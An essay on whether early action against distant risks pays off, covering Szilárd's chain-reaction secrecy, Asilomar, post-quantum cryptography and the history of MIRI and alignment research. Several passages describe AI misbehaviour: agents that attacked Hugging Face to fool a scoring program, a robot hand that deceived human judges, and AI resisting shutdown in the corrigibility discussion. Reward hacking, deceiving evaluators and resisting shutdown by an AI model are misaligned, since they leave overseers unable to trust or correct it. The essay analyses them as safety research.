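These scores are very rough. Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each case, and nobody else rated them. For more than half the cases, the highest score he thought plausible was above Szilárd's. Two criteria, years in advance and lack of feedback, account for 30 of the 44 units of weight, so different weights could easily change the order. Korzekwa also made a factual error about the top new case, antibiotic resistance, which scored 7.11. He believed that Fleming spoke more than 20 years before anyone documented bacteria resistant to penicillin, but doctors had found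 such bacteria in patients by 1942, before Fleming's warning.

The finding about feedback is more useful than the ranking. Korzekwa expected several cases to offer almost no chance to learn along the way, but in most of them people found some way to do so. The Swiss army, for example, planned its mountain fortifications by watching other countries fight. If people can usually find some feedback, AI researchers should be able to as well, unless AI is unusual. The experiments and accidents of 2026 suggest that they can for mistakes that people survive, but provide no such evidence for a mistake that ends human control.

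MIRI had asked a similar question in 2013, because it wanted to know whether anything it did would predictably improve events decades later. It hired Jonah Sinick to look at past attempts to plan that far ahead. MIRI published his findings after he had examined only a few cases, and said it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions.

One of those cases was the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who worked out over a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. His equation is still in use, but he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to be good for them. If people had believed him and burned more coal for humanitarian reasons, they would probably have done harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener did worse, predicting that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis much deeper than the Great Depression. Sinick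 thought Wiener had clung to this idea even as evidence against it came in. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about running out of resources, is famous for a failed prophecy of doom, but Sinick found that it had made careful, conditional claims and was better than he had expected.

The most encouraging story, which Sinick couldn't verify, is that the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India ten years before the country's 1991 economic crisis. The think tank seemed to achieve nothing until the crisis, when people it had influenced designed the reforms that ended the crisis. If the story is true, the think tank is an excellent example of capacity building, but nobody could have recognised it as one in 1990.

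Any list of such cases is biased. When Sinick introduced his project online in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013), Carl Shulman, who co-wrote MIRI's 2010 paper on AI risk, pointed out that many of the cases are known only because somebody turned out to be right or influential. The share of successes among them therefore means almost nothing. Another commenter offered a less successful example, the rams that the major navies fitted to their battleships for about 30 years in the nineteenth century. The rams hardly ever sank an enemy ironclad, but they hit several friendly ships in peacetime.

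### Szilárd and the chain reaction

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms can split. He reasoned that if one particle could make an atom release two more particles, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would grow very quickly. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

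The historian Alex Wellerstein argues on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilárd's patent describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor. He notes that Szilárd didn't know which element to use. The main design needed carbon and beryllium atoms to exchange pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had ever observed. Wellerstein thinks other scientists could reasonably ignore the patent. In a study for MIRI, Katja Grace found that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

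It did prepare Szilárd himself. When he learned in New York in January 1939 that uranium could split, he had already spent five years thinking about what might follow, and he immediately tried to stop physicists from publishing more. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to accept a majority decision. In February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

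A chain reaction also depends on how many neutrons each atom releases, and nobody had published that number. At the end of March Szilárd and his friends asked the French not to publish it. They had already persuaded the main American physics journal to delay papers, and Niels Bohr, two leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington had agreed to help. Joliot refused. His team had seen a misleading news story and thought the secret was already out in America. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing, and the team risked losing credit and funding if somebody else published first. Their estimate, published on 22 April, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and both countries began official uranium research.

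A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went better. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and keep the chain reaction going. Columbia asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, and he reluctantly did. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By that summer a committee of American physicists was checking every paper on fission before publication, without any help from the government.

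Grace concluded that Szilárd's secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Sinick thought Szilárd's patent showed little foresight, since any huge release of energy has obvious military uses and a Jewish refugee had good reason to hide it from the Nazis. That is too harsh on Szilárd, whom most physicists ignored for five years. But the secrecy that may have mattered came in 1940, and it concerned a measurement that nobody could have identified in 1934. Szilárd's early work was valuable mainly because it meant somebody was ready when the dangerous results appeared, which is closer to capacity building than to direct work.

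Even the best example AI Impacts found wasn't decades ahead, since only eleven years passed between Leo Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction and the first atomic bomb, and it is a single case. Ord (2022) compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby land, so it can be useful for thinking about AI but isn't a detailed guide.

### The Asilomar conference

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. The laboratory planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but Berg stopped after another scientist worried that it might spread to people. In July 1974 a committee he led asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments of this kind, and all of them did. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the pause and agreed on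 safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made these a condition of funding, and companies that didn't depend on its money followed them too.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the dangers seem to have been almost non-existent. The caution could still have been reasonable, since even a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a seven-month pause. But the scientists were dealing with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. They also deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, which were more distant worries.

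Asilomar is therefore weak evidence about starting decades early. It is better evidence that scientists can pause their research when their most respected colleagues ask them to and funders cooperate. Whether or not the danger was real, the new rules helped by forcing newcomers to the field, who had been handling microbes carelessly, to learn better habits.

Grace also asked what the precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. Suppose an organism would escape about once a month, and careful procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches. If the first escape destroys civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month. Similarly, an AI safeguard that catches half of escape attempts is worth a great deal if people can recover from the rest, but very little if they can't.

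### Preparing for quantum computers

Post-quantum cryptography is probably the clearest case of people preparing for a machine that nobody has built. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor huge numbers. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages is safe only because ordinary computers can't do this. Cryptographers began looking for replacements and held a conference on the subject in 2006. Korzekwa spent 45 minutes researching that conference but couldn't find enough information to score it.

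The work has produced standards that organisations can use. NIST, the American standards agency, published the first three on 13 August 2024, chose another method in March 2025 and was still preparing a further standard in June 2026, according to its *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page it still updates. NIST tells organisations to begin switching now. Its proposed timetable, set out in Regenscheid (2026), would discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. An executive order in June 2026 went further and set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems, according to *The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026* (2026).

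If that timetable holds, the first standards will have come 30 years after Shor's warning, and the old methods will end 41 years after it. Even this may be too slow, because a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them once a capable quantum computer exists. If a file must stay secret for 20 years and replacing the encryption takes ten, the replacement has to begin 30 years before the first such computer arrives. If it arrives in 2040, the replacement should have begun in 2010.

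This is a success for early work, but cryptographers had advantages that alignment researchers lacked. From Shor's result, they knew exactly what the future machine could do, down to the steps of the calculation. They could also test their replacements before the machine existed, since anybody can attack a proposed code with an ordinary computer. In 2022 two mathematicians broke one of NIST's remaining candidates this way, in about an hour on a single processor core. For the cryptographers' work, e, as used earlier in valuing early work, was well above zero. Nobody in 2001 could describe a future AI that precisely or test a method for controlling one.

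### What alignment researchers tried before 2018

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposed an AI that would treat its own goals as a possibly mistaken copy of what its programmers meant, and would therefore welcome correction. Nobody built one, and he later abandoned the design. In 2016 a group that included Stuart Russell published a mathematical model based on a similar idea, in which a robot is unsure what a person wants and learns by watching them. The group built the model from existing work on robot learning and economics. Yudkowsky's proposal came fifteen years earlier, but that alone doesn't show that it helped the group develop theirs.

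In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for AI called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. He never found a way to program this, and by 2013 he had set it aside as too difficult for the time being. At that point he expected about 10% of the work to be getting the AI's rule for choosing goals right, and the other 90% to be making sure the rule survived as the AI improved itself, according to a transcript published by MIRI (2014).

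MIRI's 2014 mathematical agenda was about that second part. One of its problems was how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, such as the value of a distant digit of pi. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found an answer called logical induction. They treated each probability as a price at which traders could bet on the claim, and found a way to set the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits at limited risk. Nate Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the agenda's main problems within five years, and MIRI told readers that it counted logical induction as serious progress on two or three of them.

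So the agenda succeeded by its own early measure. But logical induction is far too slow for practical systems, and AI companies don't train their models with it.

MIRI's work on shutdown had more influence. In a 2015 paper, Soares and three co-authors asked how to build an AI that wouldn't resist being switched off, a property they called corrigibility. An AI that values its task more than shutdown has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, while one that values shutdown more has a reason to get the button pressed. Balancing the two values exactly removes both reasons, but leaves the AI with no reason to keep the button working. The paper didn't solve this problem. Companies now use examples and written principles to try to train models to accept correction, an approach that uses MIRI's concept but very little of its mathematics.

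*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors at Google, OpenAI and two universities, was based on the machine learning of the time. It illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or close its eyes so that it sees no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time for, put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. The paper mostly named problems and suggested experiments. It called the closed-eyes problem "reward hacking", a term now in everyday use, which also describes what the agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to fool a scoring program.

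The line of work with the most obvious results began in 2017, when Paul Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences. People watch two short clips of an AI's behaviour and choose the better one. A second program gives each clip a score, r, and adjusts its scores until they predict the choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

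If behaviour A scores one point more than behaviour B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95% of the time. The AI then practises whatever earns high scores. From about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip that nobody had known how to specify in code.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). OpenAI also used it to train ChatGPT. Leading companies still train on human judgements in 2026, though AI models now supply many of the ratings.

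This is good evidence that early alignment research helped, because we can follow the method from the paper into the products, but it isn't evidence for starting decades ahead. The paper came five years before ChatGPT, and its experiments needed learning systems that didn't exist in 2001. The formula for comparing scores was older, but statisticians published it in 1952 for reasons unrelated to AI. The method also had a visible limit from the start. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made it look to the people judging the clips as if it were holding the ball.

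### The 2013 argument about MIRI's strategy

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three critics of their plans: Holden Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford; and Amodei, then a biophysicist there and now chief executive of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) summarized their disagreements, so readers can check who foresaw what.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2013 | His critics in 2013 | What has happened since |
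|---|---|---|---|
| Is an AI that mainly answers questions plausible? | It would be very hard to build | Steinhardt and Amodei: fairly plausible | Companies built chatbots, then turned the same models into agents |
| Will AI below human level do much to speed up later AI? | Powerful AI will involve an AI improving itself | Steinhardt: no | METR found that AI had sped up research at Anthropic |
| Can people see what goes on inside an AI? | Often not at first | Steinhardt and Amodei: it shouldn't be too hard | Researchers can explain parts of a model |
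| Will people rally behind safety? | It is hard to get them to | Karnofsky and Amodei: fairly easily | Many signed statements, but development sped up |
| Should the hardest problems wait for better AI tools? | There may be no time, and the tools may be unsafe | Karnofsky: yes, for many of them | AI does well on alignment tasks that have a score |

Neither side was clearly the better forecaster. The longest argument was about what could make an AI trustworthy. Steinhardt thought statistical testing could give strong assurance. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that behaves well in 10,000 simulations may not do so in the real world, because the real world isn't another draw from the same set. His example was an AI that makes people happy because it wants them to smile, until it becomes powerful enough to cover the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt doubted that an AI with such a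 crude idea of happiness could be capable enough to do this. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that it was the programmers who would have misunderstood what the AI wanted.

Both positions have since proved partly right. Language models understand ordinary human concepts well, as Amodei and Steinhardt expected of a capable system. But the agents in the July break-in could work out what their testers wanted and still tried to get the score by other means, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

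Steinhardt also mentioned research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky answered, "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm." Russell and Andrew Ng had published a well-known paper on the idea in 2000. Yudkowsky was right that the existing versions were narrow, since people had to specify in advance which features of the road the program would consider. But the main advocate of early work on AI goals didn't know a line of research that became one of the sources of today's methods, perhaps because he had started outside the field that builds the machines.

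The transcript also suggests a fairer way to judge MIRI's mathematics. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making an unrelated AI project safe by handing it a set of results 30 years later. He thought a project would have to be designed around safety from the beginning. No leading company built its systems that way, so it isn't surprising that these companies don't use MIRI's results. But this means MIRI's theory depended on a kind of AI development that didn't happen, which is the risk Toby Ord described when he advised people to put off specific research.

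### What MIRI concluded

MIRI has changed direction several times, according to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. It turned to alignment around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community, and took up its mathematical agenda in 2013. In 2017 it added a more practical research programme, and at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

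MIRI made policy and public communication its main work in 2023. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It also parted ways with its team of mathematical researchers in 2024. A reader of its June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) objected that the purpose of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time, so somebody should be doing the research. According to its *Research* page, MIRI now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI.

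Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with its new priorities. She thought that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term, and that technical evidence would persuade officials better than philosophical arguments. A commenter on the strategy update doubted that the research had had a fair test. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the central problem, and said that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they assumed carried light, before Einstein showed they could do without it.

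Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty supports this objection. Twenty people working for 20 years do 400 researcher-years of work. With the same invented limits as before, 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, their chance of success is log(4) / log(10,000), or about 15%. Failure was likely even if the approach was sound, so it is weak evidence about whether a larger effort would have worked. MIRI's experience is equally consistent with a problem that needed far more people in 2001 and with one that nobody could have solved before the machines existed.

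### The people, the ideas and the companies

Early work may have mattered more through the people it attracted than through its results. At a meeting in 2013, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Christiano was developing mathematics from a MIRI workshop. Four years later Christiano was first author of the paper on human preferences. Amodei and Steinhardt, who came to the meeting as critics, later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. This doesn't prove that MIRI caused the later work, since people who care about a subject will find one another anyway. But it is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two ideas, because the people who produced the useful results had worked on or argued about the earlier ideas.

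H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* treats as a moderately good example of an early warning. Wells's bombs burned for years instead of exploding once, and he offered no method for preventing them. But Szilárd read the novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the chain reaction, and later said it had helped him see what his idea might lead to.

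The most serious criticism of early work on AI risk is that it helped start the companies now racing to build AI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a MIRI conference in 2010. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to make sure advanced AI would benefit everyone, and people who left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating to tease Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, but the connections he listed are real.

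It is hard to say how much this changed. Google had a neural-network laboratory by 2011, and a breakthrough in image recognition the next year made the technology attractive to large companies. Somebody would probably have built something like ChatGPT without MIRI, but it might have come later and from people who had never heard of alignment. There would then have been more time to solve alignment, but less safety work inside the leading companies.

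Early work could shorten the remaining research, D, but it could also bring powerful AI closer, which shortens the time available, T. It increases the margin, T − D, only if it shortens D by more than it shortens T. If early researchers saved three years of later work but their warnings brought AI four years closer, people would have one year less to spare than if nobody had started. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

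Training on human preferences probably increased both a and b. It gave developers a practical way to make a model follow instructions, and it turned language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which brought in the money to build stronger ones. Christiano has defended the research partly by arguing that companies would soon have found a similar method anyway. If so, the research added little to b, but it also added less to a, because companies would soon have had the safety benefits without him.

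People who help start a project can also lose their influence over it. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their warning led to a government committee on uranium, though Grace doubts that the committee caused the later rush to build a bomb. In 1945, after Germany surrendered, Szilárd petitioned President Truman about using the bomb on Japan. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August. An assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.
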